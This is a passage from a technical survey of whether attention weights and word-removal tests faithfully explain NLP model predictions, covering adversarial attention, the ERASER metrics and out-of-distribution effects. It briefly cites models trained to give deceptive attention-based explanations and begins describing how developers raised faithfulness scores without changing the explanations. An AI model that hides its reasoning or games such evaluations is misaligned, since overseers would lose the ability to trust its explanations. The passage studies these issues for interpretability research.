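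Such weights are easy to find because the output of a two-class model depends on a single number, the weighted average $\sum_t \alpha_t z_t$, where $z_t$ is the score that the running summary at token $t$ would produce alone. Any weights with the same weighted average give exactly the same output. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, so its weights can vary in 177 independent directions while still adding up to 1 and keeping the weighted average fixed. If the BiLSTM has spread the sentiment so evenly that all the $z_t$ are nearly equal, every set of weights gives nearly the same output.

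### The dispute over detached weights

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) call the correlation experiment convincing and contest only the interventions. They object that attention weights are computed by a component that is trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace bypassed that component and searched for new weights separately for each text, so they never showed that any one model would produce all these alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also deny that an alternative explanation refutes the original, since attention may provide one explanation among several.

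Jain and Wallace had conceded some of this, noting that there may be several plausible explanations and that the adversarial weights might be unlikely under the attention layer itself.

The objection about detached weights is weak when the experiments are testing a causal claim. If someone says that the model classified a review as negative because its attention was on "waste", moving the attention to other words tests that claim, whether or not the model would ever have produced the new weights. Leave-one-out similarly tests a word's effect by deleting it, even if nobody would have written the resulting sentence. But the experiments don't refute the more modest claim that the attention layer tends to pick out informative words, because they replace the layer's weights without examining them.

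The adversarial search is also weaker evidence than the shuffling. An optimiser with 177 directions to explore will usually succeed, so its success is little evidence of how much the weights normally matter, whereas the median over random shuffles measures the effect of a typical change.

Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that an explanation must be unique if it is strictly defined as showing how the input led to the output. They agree that attention doesn't explain that link if a model can itself produce very different attention weights for the same prediction. They proposed four tests of their own, using the BiLSTM on the two-class datasets.

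### Equal weights and different random seeds

Their simplest test is to train a second model whose attention weights are always equal. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and are 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Dataset | Learned attention | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
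| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two news datasets from their later tests, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They kept SST as a borderline case.

This comparison involves two separately trained models, so it only shows whether the task needs learned attention. A model that has learned attention may still rely on it, even if another model could do without it. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) tested both questions. They trained some models with equal attention weights, and in models with learned attention they changed the weights only at test time. The performance changes below are in percentage points of accuracy, or in points of BLEU (a measure of translation quality) for Multi30k.

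| Dataset | Score with learned attention | Equal weights in training and testing | Equal weights in testing only | Shuffled weights in testing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| AG News | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| Multi30k (translation) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

On AG News, attention hardly matters, whether a model is trained without it or has its attention weights replaced after training, which supports dropping the dataset. On IMDb, a model can learn to do almost as well without attention, but replacing the weights of a model trained with attention lowers its score by about six points.

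Vashishth and colleagues conclude that attention explains predictions in tasks with two texts, and that in single-text classification it works more like a gate on each word. On SNLI, equal weights lowered their model's score by 41.8 points, from 75.7 to 33.9, which is close to guessing among three labels. Their classifier receives only a weighted sum over the first sentence, and the second sentence affects the result only through the attention weights, so equal weights remove all information about the second sentence. Neely and colleagues lost less than one point on SNLI with equal weights, so their BiLSTM must have had another way to use the second sentence. The large drop therefore depends on the architecture Vashishth and colleagues used, and it doesn't show that the highest weights fall on the right words.

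Wiegreffe and Pinter next tested how much attention varies between ordinary training runs. They trained eight models from different random seeds and measured the JSD between their attention weights and those of the original model. On SST the weights were surprisingly stable. On the negative Diabetes cases they varied a good deal even without an adversary, which makes the large distances that Jain and Wallace found there with their search less impressive. Models from different seeds may really use different words, in which case their explanations should differ, so variation between seeds does not by itself show that attention is a poor explanation.

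### Training a model to attend elsewhere

To answer their own objection about detached weights, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversary end to end. This is a complete model $a$ that learns to copy the predictions of the original model $b$ while moving its attention away from the original's. For each text, training minimises

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b).$$

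A larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on making the attention different and less on matching predictions. One set of parameters now has to work for every text. The table shows the results for $\lambda = 0.001$.

| Dataset | F1, original | F1, adversary | Mean TVD | Mean JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.690 | 0.051 | 0.646 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.030 | 0.576 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.815 | 0.038 | 0.623 |
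| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.905 | 0.022 | 0.615 |

On IMDb, the adversary comes close to the maximum JSD of 0.69 without lowering F1. On Diabetes, a larger JSD does lower F1. With a smaller $\lambda$, the adversary keeps an F1 of 0.775 but reaches a mean JSD of only 0.409. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that these results lend some support to the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they add that searching for alternative weights separately for each text greatly exaggerates the effect. For a review that begins "brilliant and moving performances", Jain and Wallace's method put all the attention on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary spread it over several.

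The trained adversary overcomes the objection about detachment, but it is a different model from the original, with different running summaries. If the two models reach the same prediction with different attention, this doesn't prove that either one's attention is misleading.

### Learned weights as a guide for a simpler model

Wiegreffe and Pinter's remaining test checks whether attention weights contain information that another model can use. They replaced the BiLSTM with a small word-by-word network like Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder. The network combines its word representations using weights that come from elsewhere and stay fixed during training and testing. If the weights mark informative words, the network should do well. These are its F1 scores.

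| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary ($\lambda = 0.001$) | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the small network performed better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. It did much worse with the adversary's weights, except on Anemia, where those weights were also closer to the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that learned attention captures something meaningful about the words that an adversary can't easily reproduce.

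This is good evidence that the learned weights aren't arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they are faithful. A person who marked the symptoms in a discharge summary might also provide excellent weights without knowing how the BiLSTM works. The Diabetes comparison is also somewhat unfair, because the adversary that supplied the weights was already a worse classifier than the original (0.690 against 0.775).

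The adversary's weights could also fail for a more basic reason. Its BiLSTM can carry the content of "brilliant" into the running summary at "by" and then attend to "by". The weights would correctly show which summary the adversary used, but the small network would have only the word "by" at that position.

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, report results that fit this account. They trained the same kind of adversary on seven classification datasets and estimated how much the running summaries at each attention rank reveal about the output (their mutual information). In normally trained BiLSTMs with this type of attention, the summaries with the highest weights were also the most informative. Agreement between the two rankings, measured by a version of Kendall's tau that emphasises the top ranks,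 averaged 0.92. It was at most 0.09 lower for the adversaries than for their normally trained counterparts. Attention can therefore be a fair guide to which summaries matter even when the heat map over words is misleading. Wen and colleagues couldn't get the adversary to produce different weights for question answering or SNLI, so it may succeed only on single texts.

### Removing weights until the decision changes

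Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, deliberately chose an easier standard for attention, testing only whether the weights correctly rank the inputs to the attention layer, regardless of what the encoder has done to the words. Their models classified questions by topic or reviews by rating, with five or ten classes. Some models had one attention layer over all the words, while others first combined words into sentences and then applied a final attention layer to the sentences.

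The procedure sets one or more weights to zero, rescales the rest to add up to 1, and reruns the classifier. For example, if the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, removing the first changes the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. Without rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero in a way that never happens in training.

They began with single weights in the sentence-level models. Removing the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, which is what a useful ranking should do. But in roughly 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision. The arithmetic of the weighted sum helps to explain this. If $S = \sum_t \alpha_t z_t$ is the score for a class before the final softmax (the step that turns scores into probabilities), removing input $k$ and rescaling lowers it by

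$$\frac{\alpha_k\,(z_k - S)}{1 - \alpha_k}.$$

With $S = 1$, removing an input with weight 0.5 and $z_k = 1.1$ lowers the score by 0.1, while removing one with weight 0.1 and $z_k = 4$ lowers it by 0.33. Removing an input with a large weight has little effect if its $z_k$ is close to the average of the others.

Serrano and Smith then removed inputs in order of attention, from highest to lowest, and counted how many they had to remove before the decision flipped. A good ranking should flip it after few removals. The ideal comparison is with the smallest set that flips the decision, but finding that set means trying an exponential number of combinations, so they compared attention with three other orders: random, by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight, and by the gradient times the weight.

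The attention order usually flipped the decision before the random order did. But in every model with an encoder, the gradient order flipped it first in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In ten of these 16 models, it did so in more than half of all texts. In the models without an encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient or better, which is another sign that the encoder's mixing of words causes much of the problem.

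This experiment compares attention with a gradient method, but it doesn't assume that the gradient is right. If a smaller set flips the decision, ranking by attention failed to find it, even if that set was found by guessing. This is an advantage over rank correlation, where a disagreement doesn't show which method is wrong.

The absolute counts are harder to interpret. In some models with recurrent encoders, nearly all the inputs had to be removed before the decision changed. If several sentences in a question each show that it is about sport, no order of removal can flip the decision quickly. Serrano and Smith also point out that flips are too coarse a measure for translation or language modelling, where almost any change might alter the next word.

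### Transformers with many heads and layers

Most of these experiments used a model with one final set of attention weights. The base version of BERT, by contrast, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and every head computes a separate weight for every pair of tokens. Each layer also adds its input to the attention output, so information can pass through even when a head gives it little or no weight.

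Alternative weights are easier to find in a Transformer, at least for one head. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) showed that a head's output doesn't determine its weights when the text has more tokens than the head has dimensions. A head in BERT has 64 dimensions, so for a text of 200 tokens, the weights from one position can vary in at least 135 independent directions without changing the head's output. The search therefore needs no tolerance for changes in output. The old objection applies here too, because this analysis leaves out the step that generates the weights, and that step restricts which weights the model can produce (*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, 2021).

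Shuffling attention weights has a different effect in BERT. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the weights in successive layers, performance fell substantially, even on tasks with a single input text. This shows that the model depends on its attention patterns to build its representations, but not that a heat map of those patterns marks the important words.

Several later tests build on the equal-weights test. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) replaced each head's attention in BERT-type encoders with its average over many texts, so that the weights no longer depended on the input. Performance fell by 8% on average, and by more in the better models. For one version of RoBERTa, accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.87 on SST-2 and from 0.78 to 0.69 on MNLI. Replacing only half of the heads barely reduced performance.

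For Llama-type generators, whether fixed attention can replace learned attention depends heavily on the task. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained a model with fixed random attention. It scored 92.56% at classifying the sentiment of Yelp reviews, against 90.55% for the standard model. In a retrieval task, where the model reads pairs of symbols and must then complete one of them, it scored 11.24% against 100%. It was also clearly worse at language modelling. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026), replacing a quarter of the heads with fixed patterns during training raised perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, by less than 1%. A researcher who wants to explain a generator through its attention should therefore check which heads respond to the input at all.

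Serrano and Smith's removal of weights carries over most directly. *WISH* (2026), a method for models that process both images and text, blocks one head's attention to chosen positions, rescales the remaining weights and measures the change in the output token's score. Its quick estimate of this change has the same form as the formula above, with gradients in place of the $z_t$. *WISH* computes the score from the representation right after the head's layer, so the test doesn't measure how the blocking would affect later layers.

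Adversarial training can also be used with BERT. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained BERT models that stayed accurate while giving almost no attention to words they needed. The guide test and the comparison of random seeds are harder to transfer. The guide test uses a word-by-word network that needs one weight per word, so researchers must first combine the weights from 144 heads into a single list, for instance by attention rollout, and the result then also depends on how they combined them. Comparing seeds is difficult because a head in one training run may have no counterpart in another.

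Newer work often intervenes on whole heads, a shift that *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) attributes partly to the 2019 findings. For example, *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) replaces heads with short programs that imitate their attention patterns, then measures how well the model performs. The programs are the explanations being tested, and a poor imitation lowers the model's performance.

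## Removing the words an explanation marks as important

Serrano and Smith tested a ranking of attention weights by setting the highest ones to zero. Researchers can similarly remove the highest-scored words from a text. This test works for any attribution method because it requires only the scores and the ability to run the model. If the model based its output on those words, removing them should change the output. The procedure has five steps.

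1. Sort the tokens by their attribution scores.
2. Decide how many of the top tokens to remove. This can be a fixed number, a share of the text, or as many as it takes to change the predicted label.
3. Choose the removal operator, which is the rule for what takes their place: nothing, a mask symbol or another word, for example.
4. Run the model on the altered text.
5. Record the fall in the probability of the original label, or whether the label changed.

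There is no standard way to do steps 2 and 3. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, delete the words because that is the popular practice. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, replace them with a mask symbol, or with an end-of-text token for GPT-2, which has no mask symbol. Both methods may give the model text unlike its training data.

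### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The most widely used scores come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that give rationales. Let $x$ be the text, $r$ the rationale, $x \setminus r$ the text without the rationale, and $m(\cdot)_j$ the probability of the label $j$ that the model predicts for the full text. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j,$$

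$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j.$$

Suppose a classifier gives "The acting is superb" a 0.90 probability of being positive, and the rationale is "superb". The probability is 0.30 without that word and 0.85 with that word alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Both are good results, since a faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is negative if removing the rationale raises the probability, which counts against the rationale. Sufficiency is negative if the rationale alone gives a higher probability than the full sentence, which counts in the rationale's favour.

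Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness cancels the model's confidence on the full text and leaves $m(r)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$, which here is 0.85 − 0.30 = 0.55. Zhou and Shah use this difference as a combined score.

Some later papers define sufficiency and comprehensiveness differently, so comparing numbers between papers requires checking the formulas. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, reverse the sign of sufficiency. They define it as $m(r)_j - m(x)_j$ so that higher is better, which turns the 0.05 above into −0.05. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), a study of explanations across languages, also marks higher sufficiency as better in its tables. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts predictions instead of measuring confidence, giving a text a sufficiency of 1 if the rationale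 alone preserves the label, so higher is again better. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) keeps the original direction but divides by the original confidence, so comprehensiveness in the example becomes 0.60/0.90 = 0.67. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) uses the same formulas as ERASER but swaps the verbal definitions of the two scores.

### Averaging over several cut-offs

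The experimenter has to choose where the rationale ends. DeYoung and colleagues first suggest the average length of the human rationales in each dataset. They also propose averaging over several cut-offs. If $r_k$ contains the tokens up to the $k$th cut-off and there are $K$ cut-offs, the averaged comprehensiveness is

$$\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r_k)_j\right],$$

and the formula for sufficiency is analogous. Their five cut-offs are the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. At $k=0$ nothing is missing and the fall is zero. If the confidence falls by 0, 0.10, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.60 at the five cut-offs, the average is 1.50/6 = 0.25.

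This average is called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). The perturbation curve, or deletion curve, plots the model's confidence against the share of tokens removed, starting with the highest-scored. A good ranking produces a steep early drop, which leaves a large area between the curve and a horizontal line at the original confidence. Some papers instead report the area under the curve, in which case lower is better. An insertion curve starts with an empty text and adds the highest-scored tokens first, so a good ranking makes it rise early. Keeping only the top tokens is the same as removing all the others, so when the average covers every possible cut-off, as in Edin and colleagues' version, sufficiency is the comprehensiveness of the reversed ranking.

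The choice of cut-offs affects the result, especially for short texts. In e-SNLI, where texts average 16 tokens, the top 1% and top 5% are each less than one token, so the number of tokens removed at these two cut-offs depends on rounding. In ERASER's longest texts, which average 4,761 tokens, the top 1% is about 48 tokens. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) averages over 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, so its figures are not directly comparable with ERASER's.

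These scores also discard much of the information in an attribution. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) objects that they treat all tokens within a rationale alike. Averaging restores some information about the order of the tokens, but not about the distances between their attribution scores.

### When two words each suffice

Now change the sentence to "The acting is superb and moving", and suppose that either adjective would be enough to make the classifier confident.

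| Words removed | Probability of positive | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | |
| "superb" | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| "moving" | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| "acting" | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| "superb" and "moving" | 0.30 | 0.60 |

A test that removes one word at a time misses both adjectives, and leave-one-out would rank "acting" above them. Removing two words shows that the model depends on the adjectives, but only if the attribution ranks both at the top. Sufficiency works better for a single word. If "superb" alone gives 0.85, its sufficiency is still 0.05, although this score does not show that "moving" would have worked equally well.

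Such pairs may also be detectable by their joint effect. In the table, removing both adjectives lowers the probability by 0.56 more than the sum of the two separate falls. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) recommends an interaction index, which measures such joint effects, to test whether losing one word can overturn a decision.

Long documents often repeat the same evidence. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined questions about long documents with charts and tables, for which annotators had marked where the answer appears. For about a fifth of the test questions from one benchmark, a necessary fact also appeared outside the marked places. The experiment tested each of four models on 25 to 32 of these questions that the model had answered correctly. Masking only the marked places left 76% to 94% of the answers correct, while masking every known copy left 20%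 to 53% correct. When a fact appeared only in the marked place, masking it left 11% to 33% correct.

Yuan and colleagues distinguish three easily confused questions: whether the answer needs a particular passage, whether it depends on the fact stated there, and which passage the model used. Masking one passage tests the first, and masking every passage that states the fact tests the second. Neither method settles the third, because when two passages state the same fact, masking either or both cannot show which one the model used.

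Redundancy also affects methods that score sentences. *Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that choose among fixed answers without generating text. It compares leave-one-out with its own method, which predicts leave-one-out scores from attention weights, by counting how often each ranks a human-marked piece of evidence first. On questions where removing one marked piece lowered the answer's probability by at least 0.05, leave-one-out trailed the attention-based method by 1.2 points on one model and 4.6 on another. On the remaining questions, it trailed by 20 to 30 points on the first model and 34 to 42 on the second.

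Part of that gap is not a failure of leave-one-out, because the model can answer some of the remaining questions without the document. A faithful attribution should not be expected to highlight a sentence the model did not need, even if annotators marked it.

### Necessary and sufficient evidence

High comprehensiveness means the prediction needed something in the rationale, while low sufficiency means the rationale is enough by itself. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) argues that it is unclear whether ordinary importance scores measure necessity or sufficiency. The paper's example is hate-speech detection. If the name of a minority group is sufficient for a classifier to report hate speech, the classifier will also flag harmless sentences that mention the group.

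*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) describes earlier work that looked for the smallest region of an input that preserves a prediction and the smallest region whose removal destroys it. In "superb and moving", either word alone preserves the prediction, so both must be removed to destroy it. In a phrase such as "not bad", removing either word destroys the positive meaning, so both are needed to preserve it.

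An attribution method can therefore do well on one score and badly on the other, as a toy model from Edin and colleagues shows. The model outputs 0.7 if word A or word B is present, plus 0.3 if C or D is present, and the text contains all four words. The following scores for two rankings are averages over removing one, two, three and four words.

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
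|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| A, C, D, B | 0.325 | 0.325 |

The first ranking puts both words of the stronger pair at the top, so removing the top two words eliminates 0.7 of the output. In the second, the top two words come from different pairs. Removing them changes nothing, because B and D remain, but keeping only those two preserves the whole output. A ranking that lists duplicates at the top therefore does better on comprehensiveness and worse on sufficiency than one that skips them.

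The toy models also show that the best possible scores depend on the model. In the example above, no ranking can exceed a comprehensiveness of 0.6. If the model instead requires both A and B for the 0.7 and both C and D for the 0.3, comprehensiveness can reach 0.925, but sufficiency can't fall below 0.65. The best scores can differ even without redundancy. For a model that adds the weights of four words, the correct ranking has a comprehensiveness of 0.75 if the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If they are 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, it scores 0.90, because the model relies on fewer words.

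Trained models differ in the same way. On short Yelp reviews, Edin and colleagues found that the highest achievable comprehensiveness was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 is nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. They found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared such scores between models without allowing for this. Their remedy is to search for the lowest and highest scores that any ranking could achieve on each text, and then rescale:

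$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}.$$

Normalising often changed which model scored better, but it had much less effect on the ranking of attribution methods within one model. Researchers comparing several methods on a single model can thus usually skip it, which avoids a search that took about ten minutes per 512-token text.

### ERASER's data and first results

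ERASER combined seven existing datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label. The tasks include judging film reviews, checking factual claims and reading reports of medical trials. Annotators may stop once they have found enough evidence, so human rationales are often sufficient but incomplete. DeYoung and colleagues therefore collected more exhaustive annotations for some or all of the test texts in three of the datasets. They offered the scores as a starting point and said that how to measure faithfulness was still an open question.

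They first compared attention, a simple gradient, LIME and random scores. The model was BERT followed by an LSTM, except on the two datasets with the longest texts, where older word embeddings replaced BERT. Each table cell gives averaged comprehensiveness, then averaged sufficiency.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | −0.002, −0.023 | 0.046, −0.138 | 0.006, −0.128 | −0.001, −0.026 |
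| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.010, 0.022 | 0.024, 0.031 | 0.028, −0.154 | 0.000, 0.005 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.129, 0.097 | 0.142, 0.112 | 0.187, 0.093 | 0.058, 0.330 |
| FEVER (factual claims) | 0.037, 0.122 | 0.059, 0.136 | 0.212, 0.014 | 0.034, 0.122 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.036, 0.052 | 0.077, 0.064 | 0.213, −0.079 | 0.029, 0.081 |
| CoS-E (commonsense questions) | 0.080, 0.217 | 0.124, 0.226 | 0.223, 0.143 | 0.072, 0.224 |
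| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.105, 0.583 | 0.180, 0.472 | 0.437, 0.389 | 0.081, 0.487 |

LIME did best on both scores on every dataset except Evidence Inference. Attention was often close to random, and on e-SNLI its top words preserved the prediction less well than random words did. But attention agreed with the human rationales better than LIME did on five of the seven datasets, so it would often have ranked higher in a comparison based on plausibility. The gradient had better comprehensiveness than attention but slightly worse sufficiency on five datasets.

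### Methods that remove words have an advantage

LIME may lead partly because it measures much the same thing as the test, which is how the output changes when words are missing, while a gradient method doesn't remove words. A method may also score better if it represents missing words the same way the test does. In Enguehard's comparison, which scored explanations by masking words, Integrated Gradients did much better when its reference used the mask symbol instead of padding.

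In the extreme case, an attribution method and the test used to evaluate it are the same calculation. Zhou and Shah prove that leave-one-out, which scores each word by the effect of removing it, is optimal on two tests that remove one word at a time. The first checks whether removing the top-scored word changes the predicted label. The second correlates the attribution scores with the effects of removing each word alone, so leave-one-out gets a correlation of 1 by definition.

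They then applied this idea to comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They searched directly for the ranking with the best difference between the two scores, instead of computing attributions and then testing them. The search builds a ranking from the top down, keeping the 100 most promising partial rankings at each step. These are the results for a BERT-type classifier on film-review sentences.

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Label changes when the top word is removed |
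|---|---|---|---|
| Direct search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 25.0% |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 25.5% |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 23.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 16.9% |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 | 26.4% |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 10.5% |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 3.4% |

Leave-one-out scores best when one word is removed, but three other attribution methods beat it on comprehensiveness, as one would expect if some sentences contain redundant evidence. The search beat LIME on both scores and took slightly less time. Zhou and Shah conclude that anyone who accepts these scores as the measure of quality should use the search itself to produce explanations.

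That conclusion is hard to avoid if one accepts the premise, but it exposes a weakness in it. Edin and colleagues mention the criticism that removal scores are themselves attribution methods, so a high score may only show that two methods are similar. This resembles the objection to rank correlation, except that the fall in confidence from 0.90 to 0.30 is a fact about the model, whichever method chose the words. It is good evidence of what happens when those words are missing, but less direct evidence of how the model used them in the full text. On data with planted evidence, Zhou and Shah's search no longer performed best in every set-up.

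### Use in studies of 2025 and 2026

*Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, describes both scores as widely adopted. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) uses them in the standard way, to compare attribution methods, and replaces the removed words with a mask symbol. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) reports the averaged scores for explanations of models trained with privacy protection, along with softer versions that mask only parts of each embedding.

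*Lost in Interpretation* uses the pair to compare explanations in a text's own language with explanations in English. If sufficiency improves while comprehensiveness gets worse, the paper takes this as a sign that the English explanations summarise the text instead of citing the evidence behind the prediction. That reading is possible, but the second ranking in the toy example has the same profile, and an explanation that cites one of two redundant passages could have it too.

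In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) used the scores to study pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it more efficient. They removed up to 16 attention layers from each of five language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. For 200 texts from each of eight datasets, they computed LIME and KernelSHAP attributions and averaged both scores over the top 10% to 50% of tokens. The scores often got worse, and they sometimes fluctuated considerably while accuracy stayed stable. Tropeano and colleagues conclude that pruning can make explanations less faithful.

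However, their formulas are the unnormalised ones from ERASER, and each pruned network is a different model with its own best possible score. If pruning led a model to spread its reliance over more words, comprehensiveness would fall even if LIME ranked those words perfectly.

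## When removing words makes unnatural inputs

Removal tests assume that a model loses confidence because evidence is missing. But confidence may also fall because the altered text is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training data. For example, a classifier trained only on complete film reviews has seen none with half their words removed.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be on ImageNet, a collection of photographs. Their network classified 76.68% of intact images correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with a constant value. Networks trained from scratch on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53% accuracy. Missing information therefore accounts for about 13 of the 76 lost points, and the unfamiliar input accounts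 for the rest.

Text classifiers have the same weakness. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) masked every token of a text, leaving no information except its length. A model should then do about as well as always guessing the most common label, but RoBERTa models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that unnatural text can make a large language model refuse to answer, and a removal test could wrongly count the refusal as an effect of losing evidence.

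### Confident answers to meaningless questions

Unfamiliar text can also leave a model too confident. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the word with the lowest gradient-based importance for as long as the prediction stayed the same. On SQuAD, where a model answers questions about a paragraph, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. By ERASER's formula, "did" has a sufficiency of 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which is an excellent score even though the word is meaningless as a rationale.

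On SQuAD, the shortest questions that preserved the model's answer averaged 2.27 words. On SNLI, where Feng and colleagues shortened only the second sentence, the average was 1.50. Crowd workers who answered the SQuAD questions scored 80.58 with the full question and 31.72 with the shortened one. Other workers compared the shortened questions with versions with random words removed, and preferred each about half the time.

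Feng and colleagues blamed overconfidence, because ordinary training doesn't teach a model to be unsure about nonsense. They fine-tuned the models to give uncertain predictions on the shortened inputs. Accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed, but the shortest SQuAD questions that preserved the model's prediction grew from an average of 2.27 words to 4.97.

Some of the strange remnants may still be faithful to the model. The paragraph stayed intact, so a model could often find a likely answer while almost ignoring the question. In one example, the paragraph gives the practice locations of two football teams, and the question asks about the Broncos. The gradient ranked "Broncos" as the least important word, and the model remained confident without it. Feng and colleagues argue that an attribution is right not to highlight "Broncos", because the fault lies in the model. The confidence score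 alone can't show whether a model is mostly ignoring the question or reacting arbitrarily to a fragment.

### What the scores depend on

A defender of removal tests can reply that the fall in confidence is real, whatever its cause. Hase, Xie and Bansal accept this in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They say that, for one trained model, the confidence undoubtedly fell because the experimenter replaced some words. Training a model on such altered texts would produce a different model.

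Readers expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data. One objection to removing words is that it can create inputs unlike any the model was trained on. The model's output on such inputs depends heavily on the network's random starting values and other training settings, so the score may not mean what readers expect.

They give the example of a BERT model that learns to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. If a researcher scores each word by masking it, the score of "superb" is

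$$f(\text{superb}) - f(\text{mask}),$$

and the mask symbol never appears in the dictionary. Suppose $f(\text{superb})$ is 0.95 in two training runs, while $f(\text{mask})$ happens to be 0.20 in one and 0.90 in the other (the numbers are invented). "Superb" then scores 0.75 in the first run and 0.05 in the second, although both models learned the same thing about the word.

The way tokens are removed affects how unfamiliar the text becomes. Hase and colleagues removed the same random tokens in five ways and compared the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa models on SNLI and SST-2. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the tokens with the mask symbol or blocked the model's attention to them. Deletion, the popular choice, gave accuracy up to 4.72 points lower than blocked attention for RoBERTa on SST-2. Replacing embeddings with zeros gave accuracy up to 10.45 points lower than the mask symbol for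 BERT.

The operator that should have produced the most natural text was often the worst. It used a language model to fill the gaps and averaged the classifier's predictions over the possible fillings, and it was regularly more than 10 points behind the best operator. Sarpong and Commey recommend generative models for keeping altered inputs realistic, but warn that the extra model also needs validation. However, accuracy is an imperfect measure of how natural a text is, because a filled-in word can fit the sentence well and still point to the wrong label.

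### Raising the score without changing the explanation

A developer can change how a model treats text with words removed without changing how it treats ordinary text. Hsia and colleagues did this deliberately to raise a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores.

1. They take a trained classifier and an attribution method. For every training text, the top-scored 10% of tokens form the rationale.
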